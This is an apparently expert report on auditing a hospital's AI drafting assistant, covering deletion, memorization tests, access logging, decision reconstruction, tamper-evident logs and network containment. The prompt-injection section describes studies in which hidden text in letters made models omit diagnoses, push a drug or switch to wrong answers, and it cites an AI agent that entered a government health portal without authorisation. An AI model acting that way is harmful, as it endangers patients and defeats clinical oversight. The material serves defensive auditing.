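The vendor's software logs every request, and a nightly backup copies the log. An error report may also include the request, and the company that runs the model may keep its own record to detect abuse. Any of these copies could later become training data.

A contract clause against data reuse gives the hospital a remedy if the vendor breaks it and the hospital finds out. But it is weak evidence of what happens to the data, because the vendor's lawyer can sign it without knowing what the engineers' error reports contain, whereas a deletion test examines the systems themselves.

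For this test, the hospital uses two similar marker patients and orders the vendor to delete one patient's data. After the contract's deletion deadline, say 30 days, the vendor's staff search for both patients while the auditor watches. Finding the remaining patient shows that the search works. The vendor passes if its staff find that patient only in the places it listed beforehand and find no trace of the deleted patient in any of those places, including at the subcontractor. The most likely failure is that the vendor clears its main database but forgets the copies made for error reports and usage statistics.

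Deleting every record with the right label may still leave the information in other records. *MemLeak* (2026) tested an assistant whose memory held text and pictures about invented people. After the testers deleted the text of a fact and the pictures tagged with it, 12.0% of their questions still recovered the fact from the remaining pictures. The profiles weren't medical, but a hospital can similarly delete an HIV diagnosis and leave a medication list that reveals it. The deletion order should therefore cover summaries, drafts and index entries derived from a record.

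Training is the hardest kind of reuse to detect. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small models for computer security teams, shows what a proper test involves. The experimenters planted 20 markers, ten times each, among 3,000 ordinary records and trained a model on them. For each marker *c* they also made a set *V* of 100 similar strings that the model had never seen, then ranked the marker and its variants by how predictable the model found them. The marker's exposure is

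Exp(*c*) = log₂(|*V*| + 1) − log₂ rank(*c*)

A marker to which the model assigns a higher probability than all 100 variants has rank 1 and an exposure of log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. A marker the model was not trained on should rank near the middle, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit.

A hospital can rarely run this test. It needs the model's probabilities for exact strings, which a vendor may not expose, and it needs to know which of the vendor's models to examine. A marker that occurs once is harder to detect than one that occurs ten times. The vendor may also exclude test accounts from its training data, in which case markers in a test copy would not show whether it trains on real patients' data. Some hospitals keep a few invented patients in the live system and could put markers there, if they make sure that nobody bills or treats those patients. Even then, failing to detect the markers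 is weak evidence that the vendor did not train on the hospital's data. The remaining option is to use a contractual right to audit to inspect how the vendor selects its training data.

A hospital lacks even the weak evidence when it has no contract with the company. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from Ontario's privacy commissioner to a hospital, describes such a case. A doctor left the hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of its liver rounds never removed his personal email address from the invitation. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool, on his own device. The tool found the meeting in his calendar, joined the rounds without notice and recorded the doctors as they discussed seven patients. The hospital learned of this when the tool emailed the participants a summary and a link to the transcript.

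The hospital asked all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email, and 53 replied that they had deleted it or never received it. The hospital also asked the former doctor to contact Otter.ai to have the recording deleted, but he didn't respond to that request. In October 2025, more than a year after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that anyone had asked the company or that it had deleted anything. The commissioner's office told the hospital to make the request itself.

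After the breach, the hospital blocked transcription tools on its own network. The block would not have prevented the breach, because the doctor had left the hospital and the tool joined through a meeting link. The commissioner's office recommended a virtual lobby where the host admits each participant, and an audit of how the hospital removes leavers' access, including calendar invitations. An auditor can easily test both by checking whether any of ten recent leavers still has a working invitation, then trying to join a test meeting under an unknown name.

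### De-identification as a substitute

A vendor may respond to these concerns by removing names and other identifiers before storing data. De-identification reduces the harm when a log leaks or an engineer reads a chart, but it doesn't keep one patient's information out of another's draft. A penicillin allergy in the wrong patient's draft is dangerous even without a name attached.

Separating identifiers from clinical data is also hard in free text. Lee, Banerjee and Lee put identifiers behind one tool and clinical data behind two others, but they note that this division doesn't hold for notes that contain identifiers. Software that deletes names and dates may leave a sentence about the mayor's wife falling at the opening of the new swimming pool. An auditor can put twenty such sentences into the marker charts and count how many are still recognisable in the vendor's stored copy.

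The risk of re-identification also depends on what other people can later do with the data. *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* (Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina, 2026) discusses this for federated learning, in which hospitals jointly train a model by exchanging changes to its parameters instead of records. Attackers can sometimes infer patient data from those changes. Because the methods of attack keep improving, the paper proposes treating the changes as personal data whenever the underlying records aren't anonymous, even if tests show a low risk. This cautious position suits an auditor, who can test only today's methods. A hospital should use de-identification in addition to separation and deletion, not in place of either.

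### Record text and instructions

The vendor's software joins its standing instructions, the chart and the scanned letters into one long text, which the language model processes as a single sequence. Headings can mark where the instructions end, and developers train models to give the instructions priority. These measures make the model more likely to treat a letter as information, but nothing enforces it. Language models have no equivalent of the safeguard used with databases, where a program can send a command and a patient's surname separately so that the database never runs the surname as a command.

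*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as input that a model interprets as instructions rather than data. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect form, where the text arrives in a document, as a confusion about authority. Someone who writes a web page can decide what it contains but has no right to direct the software that reads it, and the same is true of a clinic whose letter is read by a hospital's assistant. Staff who handle the letter may not see the injected text, since *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* explains that attackers can hide it in invisible characters, a file's metadata or an image.

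The highest success rates come from attacks that altered the patient's message on its way to the model, rather than text in the chart. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in 108 simulated patient conversations with three small commercial models. The models gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 when the message was unaltered. In a follow-up on three of the leading models of 2025, 14 of 15 attempts got a model to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy. A real attacker would need control of the patient's browser or of software between patient and model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that attacks through the user's own request generally worked better on medical agents than attacks through retrieved notes, so the 94.4% probably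 overstates the risk from a scanned letter. It also found that newer models completed clinical tasks better but were hardly more secure.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested something closer to the case of the letter in *The Model Knows Better*. They took 591 questions from American medical licensing exams and added a passage to the end of each patient's record, arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. They counted a success when a model that had answered correctly without the passage switched to that wrong answer, which happened in 28.7% of cases with Qwen3.8-27B and 52.2% with Llama-3.3-70B. Having several copies of the model discuss the case hardly helped Qwen (26.8%) and made Llama worse (60.9%), since every copy read the same passage.

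The best existing filter reduced the team figures to 15.0% and 23.9%. The filters worked well against passages that gave the model an order, but much less well against a note attributing the wrong answer to a team of specialists. Even with the best defence against it, this attack succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. The note contains no command, so even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would let it through.

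Although the passage had misled the model, the model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time when Sakib and colleagues asked in a separate step whether the patient's findings supported it. They used this result to build a defence that separates findings from opinions, then checks each opinion against the findings. The defence reduced the attack's success rate against the teams to 3.7% and 7.4%. It did less well on free-text advice, which is closer to what the example assistant produces. On questions with unsafe recommendations in the retrieved documents, 12% to 20% of answers were still harmful.

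That set comes from Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, who tested 13 models and graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. They found that a defence can reduce the number of harmful answers without reducing the number of severely harmful ones. About a quarter of the automated gradings were unreadable and counted as unsafe, so the absolute rates are probably too high. Severity still matters for an audit, because a simple count of altered drafts gives a changed greeting the same weight as a tripled dose.

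Omissions are harder to notice than bad advice. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used two methods to hide text in 50 real discharge letters so that Gemma-3-27B would leave diagnoses out of its summaries. An automated judge that saw only the summaries flagged 2 of 50 with one method and 1 of 50 with the other, and two physicians who rated a sample of the answers also flagged almost none. In a second task, the hidden text promoted a particular blood-pressure drug. With the more effective method, the model recommended the drug in all 50 cases, and the judge flagged none of those answers. A reader who also had the original letter would be more likely to spot an omission, but doctors use these summaries partly to avoid reading the letters.

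Hauke and colleagues detected most of the omissions by translating the model's internal activity into words, which exposed the hidden text in 49 and 45 of the 50 cases. The method caught only 7 of 50 cases of the drug insertion that had worked every time. It also requires access to the model's internals, which the example hospital doesn't have.

To test the assistant, the auditor makes two versions of 30 invented charts that differ only in one scanned letter. In some charts the altered letter contains a harmless instruction about formatting, in others an unfounded recommendation for a drug, and in others a request to leave out a diagnosis. The assistant processes each version five times because its drafts vary between runs, which gives 300 drafts. The auditor compares the proposed orders between versions and checks every note against a list of diagnoses that it must contain, because someone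 reading only the draft would miss the omissions. Some letters should contain sound recommendations drawn from real specialists' practice, because a filter that deletes all advice would also remove advice the patient needs.

Published results suggest that most models would fail a test requiring that no draft ever change. The promise to the board that nobody can make the assistant obey a sentence in a letter is therefore probably false, and the audit report should record that. The hospital could keep a promise that limits the consequences. Whatever a letter contains, the assistant will read no other patient's chart, send nothing outside its usual path, and label any proposed order that rests only on an outside letter. The auditor can require zero exceptions to all three, because ordinary software around the model can enforce them. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) likewise argues for controls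 in the software that runs the workflow instead of relying on the model to recognise suspicious text.

### Tying each access to a purpose

Someone with permission to open a chart can still open it for an improper reason. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 298* (2025), three hospitals reported that a physician had searched their shared record system for newborn boys and then offered the parents circumcisions through his private practice. He had valid access to the system, so neither a check of his permissions nor a log of who opened which chart, but not why, would have revealed anything wrong.

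The same gap is wider for software that can open thousands of charts in an hour. Flores Ceballos and colleagues propose that record systems log every access by an AI agent with a defined purpose, the agent's own machine identity, and a responsible person or organisation. They intend this for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that every EU member state must have by August 2027, but have not tested it. In their example, an agent that arranges follow-up after a hospital stay would be allowed to read appointments, referrals and pending test results. Opening anything else should lead to the same review as unjustified access by a member of staff.

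For the example assistant, a complete log entry would name the visit for which it is drafting a note, the assistant's own account and software version, and the doctor who pressed the button. The auditor samples 50 of that account's chart readings from the record system's log, including some from the middle of the night, and checks each against the appointment book. The hospital passes if every reading matches a visit that was open at the time and included only data listed in the inventory. Common shortcuts would make the log useless for this test. The software may record "treatment" as the purpose of every access, several tools may share one account, or the assistant may use the doctor's own login, which makes its readings look like hers.

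Recording the purpose of each access in a log helps an auditor afterwards, but checking each request beforehand can prevent improper access. Lee, Banerjee and Lee tested such a check on the requests for identifiers that DeepSeek V4 Pro had made under the strictest policy. Of these, 1,356 were unnecessary and 3,832 were necessary. When DeepSeek V4 Pro reviewed its own requests, it let through 0.9% of the unnecessary ones and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 let through none of the unnecessary requests and blocked 0.6% of the necessary ones. Both models had the exact criterion that the experimenters had used to label the tasks, so results in a hospital would probably be worse.

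A fixed rule that allowed identifiers only for certain tasks made no errors, which was guaranteed because it used the experimenters' own labels. The example assistant has one button and one task, so a fixed list of permitted data should be enough. A reviewing model becomes useful only if staff can type free-form requests. In either case, the auditor should count necessary accesses that were blocked as well as improper ones that were allowed. At one policy level in the experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 never looked at an identifier unnecessarily, but it skipped 15.4% of the lookups its tasks required.

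## Reconstructing a single decision

The example hospital has also promised its board that staff can retrieve any past request to the assistant and its result. This promise matters most after something goes wrong, when a patient or a coroner asks about a particular prescription. People who ask such questions often confuse three demands: tracing what happened, replaying the computation, and explaining why the model produced its output. A hospital may meet one of these fully and another not at all.

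### Tracing, replaying and explaining

The reconstruction test examines tracing, which is possible only if records were made at the time of the decision. Replaying a decision means running the same version of the system on the same input and comparing the outputs. The hospital needs the stored input and a working copy of the old version with its old settings. Explaining a decision means identifying what in the input and the model led to the output, which requires access to the model and an analysis method that works on that type of model.

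| | Tracing | Replaying | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Possible if the hospital keeps the input values, the score and any alert | Exact, if someone keeps the formula in use that day | Exact for a weighted sum, harder for a large set of decision trees |
| Image reader | Possible if the hospital keeps the image as the software received it, the finding and the version | Usually the same finding from the same version, though a borderline image may flip on different hardware | Approximate; a heat map shows which areas affected the output, but not why |
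| Language model | Possible if someone keeps the whole request, the raw output and the version | Seldom word for word on a shared server | No dependable method |

An auditor can demand tracing for every system, because tracing depends on record-keeping and hardly at all on the type of model. The other two demands need more care, and the hospital can't keep a policy's promise of "full explainability" for a language model.

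### How much a log explains about a risk score

A simple risk score multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so each product is that input's exact contribution to the score. In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) logged these contributions to see whether an auditor could use them to find a bias planted in the data.

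They invented 1,000 patients with four characteristics (age, body mass index, whether they had another illness, and gender) and generated each patient's readmission within 30 days from a formula. The formula gave men a lower chance of readmission than equally sick women, through a gender weight of −0.30. Alu and colleagues then trained two models on 700 of the patients and tested them on the other 300. One was a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability:

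logit(*p*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁·age + *w*₂·BMI + *w*₃·illness + *w*₄·gender

The other was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. For every prediction, the software logged the time, the model version and the inputs. It also logged the size of each term for the regression, and the patient's path through each tree for the forest.

The regression's gender weight was −0.733, which lowers a predicted risk of 50% for a woman to 32% for an otherwise identical man. It identified 70.6% of the women who were readmitted and 45.0% of the men. When Alu and colleagues switched the gender of patients close to the decision threshold, the regression's prediction changed for 53 of 95 patients and the forest's for 31 of 78. The log showed exactly how the regression had treated each man, but Alu and colleagues concede that following a decision through the forest was harder.

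The study is less convincing as proof that such an audit detects bias reliably. Alu and colleagues report detecting bias at all five planted weights, from −0.10 to −0.80, but they never ran the audit on data with no planted bias. In each run, the model learned a weight between 0.28 and 0.43 more negative than the planted one, so an unbiased dataset might well have failed the audit too. Removing gender from the inputs narrowed the gap between the shares of women and men flagged from 17.4 percentage points to 8.9. Alu and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap arose because other inputs acted as proxies for gender, but they describe no link between gender and the other inputs in their invented data, and chance may be the better explanation.

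The auditor also did not need a log to find the main gap, which anyone could calculate from the predictions, the outcomes and the patients' gender. The regression's weights are also visible in the model. A log is useful because it can show which weights the hospital was using on the day of a disputed score. The simulation did not cover image-reading or language models, which have no such list of exact contributions.

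### Why a language model may not repeat itself

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but two identical requests can still produce different drafts.

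Part of the reason is that computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a calculation can change its result. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives a small example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Rounding affects a replay only if the computer does the calculations in a different order. A September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, attributes this variation mainly to the changing load on the server. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums. The assistant's draft can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens comes first, and everything the model writes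 afterwards builds on that token.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. All runs matched when the software did its calculations the same way regardless of batch size, which took about 34% more computing. Morph sells code-editing models and reports these results second-hand, so they show only roughly how large the effect is. They do suggest that a hospital could replay a run exactly if the company running the model offered this and someone paid for it.

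Changing the model affects a replay far more than rounding does. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of Hyperscribe, a scribe made by Canvas Medical, a record-system company, on 823 cases. They scored the notes against lists of what a good note for each case should contain. Three rounds of changes to the instructions and data formats left the median score between 83% and 84%. The median then rose from 83.3% to 94.7% in the next version, which used newer language models. Anyone who used that version to investigate an older note would have been studying a different system.

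Version pinning prevents silent changes of this kind. The vendor requests the model by an identifier that always refers to the same build, instead of a name that refers to the newest one. This works only while the company running the model keeps the old build available, and it doesn't cover the vendor's own standing instructions, which need a version number too. The hospital should therefore store the exact text of every output, so that it can see what the doctor saw without rerunning the assistant.

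Replay can still show whether an output was typical. If the hospital sends a stored request to the pinned version twenty times and gets the disputed drug nineteen times, the system regularly proposes that drug, which will affect other patients. If it gets the drug once, the original proposal may have been a rare result, which is harder to prevent by changing the instructions.

### The proof drill

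Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager who works on the governance of large software systems, proposes an exercise to test whether an organisation can trace a decision (*Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, The Regulatory Review, March 2026). Staff from several departments reconstruct one recent real case within a time limit and compile a short file that an independent reader must be able to follow from beginning to end. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations hold exercises because written emergency plans often fail the first time anyone tries them.

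The file must have four parts. The event trail records the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, with the time of each. The system record identifies the model or build in use at the time, its instructions and main settings, and the approval of any important change. The chain of reliance lists the inputs that materially shaped the outcome and their sources, in a form the reader can verify. The accountability record names the owner and lists the checks performed, the monitoring results for the period, and the reasons for any later changes.

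Bouzoukas adds two limits to keep the work manageable. A case qualifies only if the model's output changed a consequential step, such as a patient's priority, from what it would have been without the model. Staff may redact sensitive data or replace them with structured summaries, as long as the reader can still check the evidence. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows but says the right time depends on the risk. If staff can't complete the file, he treats this as a sign of a weak control, not proof of wrongdoing, and says the control needs an owner, a repair and a repeat test.

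The proposal covers AI-supported decisions in general, and Bouzoukas reports no trial of it. Its main advantage is that it tests records by using them, while most reviews of record-keeping examine the policy. But a drill can be too easy. Managers who choose the case will probably pick one with tidy records, and a date announced months ahead gives staff time to prepare. The auditor should choose the case from the pharmacy's or the complaints department's records and start timing the drill when naming the case. Even a complete file shows only that the records exist and agree with each other, and they may all contain the same error.

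### The fields and the standards that carry them

Hospitals can keep most of these records in two existing formats from FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data from the organisation HL7. *Resource AuditEvent* defines a record of who did what, when, where and why. The software that responds to a request usually writes this record as the event happens. *Resource Provenance* defines a record of how a piece of data came to be in its present form, which the software that created or changed the data writes.

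For the example assistant, an AuditEvent would show that the assistant's account read the allergy list at 10:41. A Provenance record attached to the finished order would show that the assistant drafted it on the doctor's behalf, which sources the assistant used, and that the doctor verified the order.

| Part of the file | Fields for the example assistant | Where FHIR can hold them |
|---|---|---|
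| Event trail | Patient, visit and doctor; the request as sent; the raw output; the draft as displayed; the doctor's edits and signature; a time for each | AuditEvent for each step, Provenance for the signed order |
| System in force | Builds of the model, the vendor's software and the hospital's gateway; standing instructions; temperature; approval of the last change | A device record and a stored prompt, both linked from Provenance; approvals elsewhere |
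| Chain of reliance | Each list, result, note and letter in the request, with its version, date and origin | The source entries in Provenance |
| Accountability record | Owners; checks; monitoring results for that month; later changes and the reasons for them | Mostly outside FHIR, in the committee's files |

A link to "the medication list" opens the list as it is today, which may differ from the one the assistant received. HL7 requires references in a Provenance record to include a version wherever the version matters, but it doesn't require every record system to keep old versions. The auditor can check whether a system does by changing a test patient's medication list after the assistant has read it, then trying to open the earlier list from the Provenance record.

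The standard also requires little content. A Provenance record must identify the data in question and at least one responsible person, organisation or device, but the sources and even the time are optional. A record that named only the order and the assistant would conform to FHIR and still fail the drill.

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* fills in some of what is missing by providing a label for data that an AI system produced or altered. It also sets out how to record the model's name and version, whether the model is deterministic, the prompts, the patient data supplied, any automated checks and any human reviewer. The guide is not final. HL7 had published no official version when it balloted the guide in January 2026, and a later build numbered 1.0.0 still carries a notice that it is not an authorised publication.

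HL7's guide relies on the software that produces the data to declare that AI was involved, and it offers no way to detect unlabelled AI content. An auditor who searches the record system for the label will therefore find only the vendors that comply.

### A drill on a disputed prescription

Suppose a 74-year-old woman who takes spironolactone for heart failure visits a clinic on 3 November with a urinary infection. The AI assistant proposes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for seven days. The doctor shortens the course to five days and signs the order. Four days later the woman is in hospital with a dangerously high potassium level, a known risk of taking the two drugs together. Her daughter asks whether the computer chose the antibiotic and whether it had information about the spironolactone.

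The auditor picks this case for a drill. The staff have 72 hours, starting at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The independent reader is a pharmacist from another hospital who has never used the assistant.

By Monday afternoon they have the event trail. The record system's log shows that the doctor pressed the button at 10:41:07. Two seconds later the gateway sent the request, and its stored copy includes the spironolactone and a potassium result from September. The vendor's log contains the raw output, which came back at 10:41:31 and included the seven-day course. The record system also has the doctor's change and her signature at 10:44:02, and the pharmacy recorded handing over the tablets. The hospital can already answer the daughter's questions. The assistant did propose the antibiotic, and the information it received did include the spironolactone.

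The chain of reliance takes longer to reconstruct. Ward doctors stopped the woman's spironolactone when she was admitted, so her current medication list no longer shows it. Without the gateway's copy of the request, the pharmacist might have concluded that the assistant never received the information that she had been taking it. The copy also includes a three-year-old letter from another clinic that recommends the same antibiotic. The staff can show that the letter was in the request, but not whether it influenced the model.

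Then the pharmacist asks which model made the proposal. The inventory lists a build that the hospital's committee approved in August. The vendor's log has only a product name, which refers to whichever build the model company is running at the time. After two days of emails, the vendor finds out that the model company replaced the build without notice, moving its customers over in stages between 28 October and 6 November. Each response carried a build identifier, but the vendor's software discarded it, so nobody can now establish which of the two builds proposed the antibiotic.

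The file fails here. The accountability record is also incomplete, because nobody approved the newer model and the hospital's monitoring results are for October, when nearly all requests went to the older one. The failure means that the hospital can't show that the system it tested and approved was the one it used on this patient. It doesn't prove that the new model caused the harm, or that the old one would have proposed something safer. A replay can't repair the file, since the old build is no longer available and the result from the new one might not apply.

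The integration engineer becomes responsible for closing the gap. She has the vendor pin the build and store the identifier from every response, and the hospital amends the contract to require the vendor to announce build changes. The gateway then compares each identifier with the approved one and alerts her to any difference. Because only the model company vouches for the identifier, she also sends the same twenty invented charts to the assistant every night. Some of the wording will vary, but a sudden change in the drugs it proposes is a reason to call the vendor. The auditor repeats the drill with an order signed after these fixes.

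### Detecting altered logs

The drill relies on logs that the vendor or the hospital could have edited after the complaint. HL7 advises that servers should generally reject requests to change or delete AuditEvent records. That stops ordinary users, but an administrator with direct database access can still alter the records. A hash chain makes such changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

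A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another text with a given code. In a chain, the software calculates each code from the new entry *e* together with the previous code:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

The disputed order might produce these three entries, with invented codes cut to four characters.

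| Entry | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41:09 request sent | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:41:31 output received, seven-day course | a93b |
| 3 | 10:44:02 doctor signs, five-day course | 05d2 |

If someone later changes "seven" to "five" in the second entry, to make it look as though the doctor accepted the proposal unaltered, the recalculated code is no longer a93b. The third code stops matching too, because the software calculated it from a93b. To hide the edit, the person would have to recalculate every code from the second entry onwards, which takes seconds for someone who controls the whole log. The vendor should therefore send its latest code to the hospital every night, and the hospital should keep it where the vendor can't reach it. The auditor recalculates the chain and compares the result with the hospital's copy.

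HL7 Austria's *Resource Profile* (2026), a draft proposal for using FHIR under the EU AI Act, requires each AI log entry to carry a cryptographic signature or a verification hash. Separate signatures would reveal a changed entry but not a deleted one, unless the entries are also numbered or linked.

An intact chain proves only that nobody has altered the entries since the hospital received the code. An entry may have been false when the software wrote it, and an event that the software never logged leaves no break in the chain. Comparing independent logs can reveal some of these missing events, but not those missing from every log. HL7 recommends that every system involved in an event record it, and treats fewer entries than expected as a warning sign. If the hospital's gateway recorded 412 requests on 3 November and the vendor's log has 409, someone has to account for the other three.

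### Finding the stage that failed

To repair the assistant after it proposes the wrong drug, developers need to know where the error arose, because several pieces of software handle the data between the chart and the proposal. Hyperscribe logs each of its four stages separately, so its developers can look for the first stage at which an error appears. The first stage turns the audio of a visit into a transcript with speaker labels, and the second turns the transcript into instructions such as "add a diagnosis". The third converts each instruction into structured values, such as a diagnosis code, and the fourth converts the values into commands that change the chart.

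Shah and colleagues describe a note that recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. They traced the error to the second stage, where the instructions to the model were vague about who was speaking, and rewrote only those instructions. Clinicians had made eight complaints of this kind among 107 comments over three months, and the number then fell to two. But the team also changed its speech-recognition provider, so the drop doesn't confirm that the instructions caused the errors.

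The paper shows that investigators can trace an error to a stage if the system is designed for it, but not how often they succeed. It doesn't count how many errors came from each stage, and its list of investigations includes a case where one patient's data contaminated another's, marked "root cause unclear". Four of the nine authors work for Canvas Medical, which funded the study.

Hyperscribe records prompts, responses and model settings only when someone has switched on audit logging, so an auditor should check that setting in the live system. The software also retries when a model returns output in the wrong format. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note had at least one error, and retries resolved most of them. A single note can therefore involve several model responses, so the log should keep the rejected ones and mark the one the software used.

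For the example assistant, the equivalent would be to store the text gathered from the chart, the complete prompt including the vendor's instructions, the raw output and the structured order. If the raw output contains "5 mg" and the order contains "50 mg", the error arose when the output was converted into an order, and changing the model would not fix it.

### Sensitive logs, storage and stated reasons

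Privacy officers may rightly object that a log of every request is a second copy of the charts. HL7 warns in its guide on AI that stored prompts may contain patient data, and its ballot text for the next release of FHIR describes audit records as "very sensitive information" that requires tightly controlled access.

Under that text, HL7 would show patients only the entries about themselves, with parts masked where necessary. The hospital can reduce the risk by encrypting the full requests, keeping them on its own servers, and logging everyone who opens them.

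Alu and colleagues suggest replacing patients' identifiers in the log with hashes. An ordinary hash gives little protection, because anyone can hash every possible eight-digit patient number and look for a match. The hospital needs a hash that also depends on a secret key. It should also store the requests outside the chain and put only their hashes in it, so that it can delete a patient's text when the law or a contract requires it and still verify the chain.

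Storing text costs very little. Hyperscribe used at most about 44,000 tokens of input and 13,000 of output per note. At roughly four characters per token, that is under a quarter of a megabyte, so a hospital with a thousand visits a day would collect about 83 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. Audio and images take far more space, but hospitals already archive their scans and can log a reference to them. Most of the expense is staff time to secure the logs and keep them searchable. HL7 cautions that recording the whole process is verbose and may not be justified after a system's first period of use. Recording less may be reasonable for software that tidies a note's layout, but a dispute over a drug order can arise years after launch.

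Vendors can have a language model write a justification for each proposal and store it in the log. But the justification is also generated text, and the model may produce a sensible one for a proposal that came about in some other way. In experiments by Sakib and colleagues, models that had followed a misleading passage usually rejected it when asked separately whether the patient's findings supported it. A log should therefore label a stated reason as model output, not as the cause of the decision.

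This also limits the chain of reliance in a proof drill. The records can show what a language model received, but not which inputs "materially shaped" its answer. In the disputed case, the hospital could get closer to an answer by running the stored request fifty times with the old clinic letter and fifty times without it, then comparing how often the assistant proposes the antibiotic. If the proposals fell from 45 to 10 without the letter, the letter would clearly matter to the model under test. But the August build is gone, so the hospital could test only its replacement, and it would still not know whether the letter had influenced the order the doctor signed.

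## Testing network containment

The example hospital promised its board that the vendor's servers exchange traffic only with the hospital's gateway and the company that runs the model. An unlisted connection would break this promise without changing the assistant's draft notes, so nobody would notice it by reading them. In several cases in 2026, AI agents entered outside systems without authorisation. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes one such case, involving a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

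### Following one request

Segmentation divides a network into zones with firewalls between them, so that a computer in one zone can reach only the parts of the others that it needs. HHS, the US health department, recommends segmentation in *Cybersecurity Practices for Medium and Large Healthcare Organizations* and suggests separate zones for medical devices, database servers and vendors' systems, among others. In the example hospital, the assistant's gateway has its own zone. The firewall lets the gateway fetch chart text through the record system's interface when the doctor presses the button, but it would block a connection from the gateway to an infusion pump or the payroll server.

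The gateway then has to send the text out of the hospital. Under default-deny egress, the firewall blocks every outgoing connection except to destinations on an approved list, the allowlist. HHS advises default-deny rules in both directions at the edge of a hospital's network. It acknowledges that limiting outgoing connections is hard across a whole organisation, but suggests doing so for highly sensitive zones. The gateway's zone is a good place to start because the gateway handles whole charts and needs to connect to very few destinations.

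An allowlist can identify a destination by its name or by its numeric address. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for AI agents, requires a firewall that can filter by name, because the numeric addresses of cloud services keep changing. Engineers without such a firewall may be tempted to approve every address of the company that hosts the vendor's servers. HHS urges caution about doing this, since attackers can use the same hosting companies.

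The right length for the allowlist depends on the job. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested AI coding agents under security restrictions with an allowlist of 205 entries, while the example gateway needs only a handful. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) propose matching controls such as containment to an AI system's authority, because a mismatch creates either risk or needless friction. They derived this from interviews with 18 senior practitioners, none of them in health care, and have not yet tested it.

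The request also needs a key, a secret code that proves to the vendor that the request comes from the hospital. A credential broker keeps such keys away from the software that uses them. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a design in which an AI agent holds only a placeholder, and a proxy outside the agent's environment replaces it with the real key when a request goes to an approved host. The proxy also removes the key from replies. With a broker like this, someone who took over the gateway's software couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere. But they could still send requests through the broker, so it wouldn't protect the charts.

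The vendor runs the request in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the software can access only the files and connections it needs. A micro-virtual machine is a stronger sandbox than an ordinary container because it gives each job its own kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers on one machine share a kernel, so a fault in it affects all of them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if a component inside it can use helper tools that run outside. The auditor should ask the vendor whether the assistant can use such tools.

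The vendor's sandboxed software can connect only to the company that runs the model. It returns the draft note and proposed order in its reply to the gateway's request, so the vendor doesn't need to open a connection into the hospital. If text in a scanned letter causes the model to try to send the chart to a website, the vendor's firewall still blocks the connection.

### Comparing the map with the traffic

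To test containment, the auditor first asks the hospital and the vendor for a dated map of every connection the assistant needs. The map should give each connection's endpoints, purpose, permitted times and owner. The hospital has to hand it over before anyone records traffic, or its engineers could copy the map from the recording. A hospital needs this map whether or not the proposed HIPAA rules on network maps and segmentation become final.

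The auditor then has the hospital record the gateway's traffic for 30 days. Flow records are enough. They list the endpoints, time and size of each connection without storing any patient's text. HHS suggests searching these records for unusual traffic, such as an infusion pump contacting a server on the internet. The firewall should record the traffic, because a faulty or compromised gateway could leave out its own connections. The 30 days should include a software update and several weekends. The recording may still miss a connection that occurs once a quarter, so the auditor also reads the firewall's rules and asks about any that no traffic used.

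Comparing the map with the records might produce the following results for the example assistant.

| Connection | On the map | In the records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway to the record system's interface | Yes | Every working day | Match |
| Gateway to the vendor's request address | Yes | 9,064 connections, 700 MB sent | Match; the gateway's own log also has 9,064 requests |
| Gateway to the vendor's backup address | Yes, if the main one fails | None | Untested; include it in the disconnection test |
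| Gateway to the vendor's update server | Yes, on Sunday nights | Every Sunday night and one Wednesday afternoon | Ask who approved the Wednesday update |
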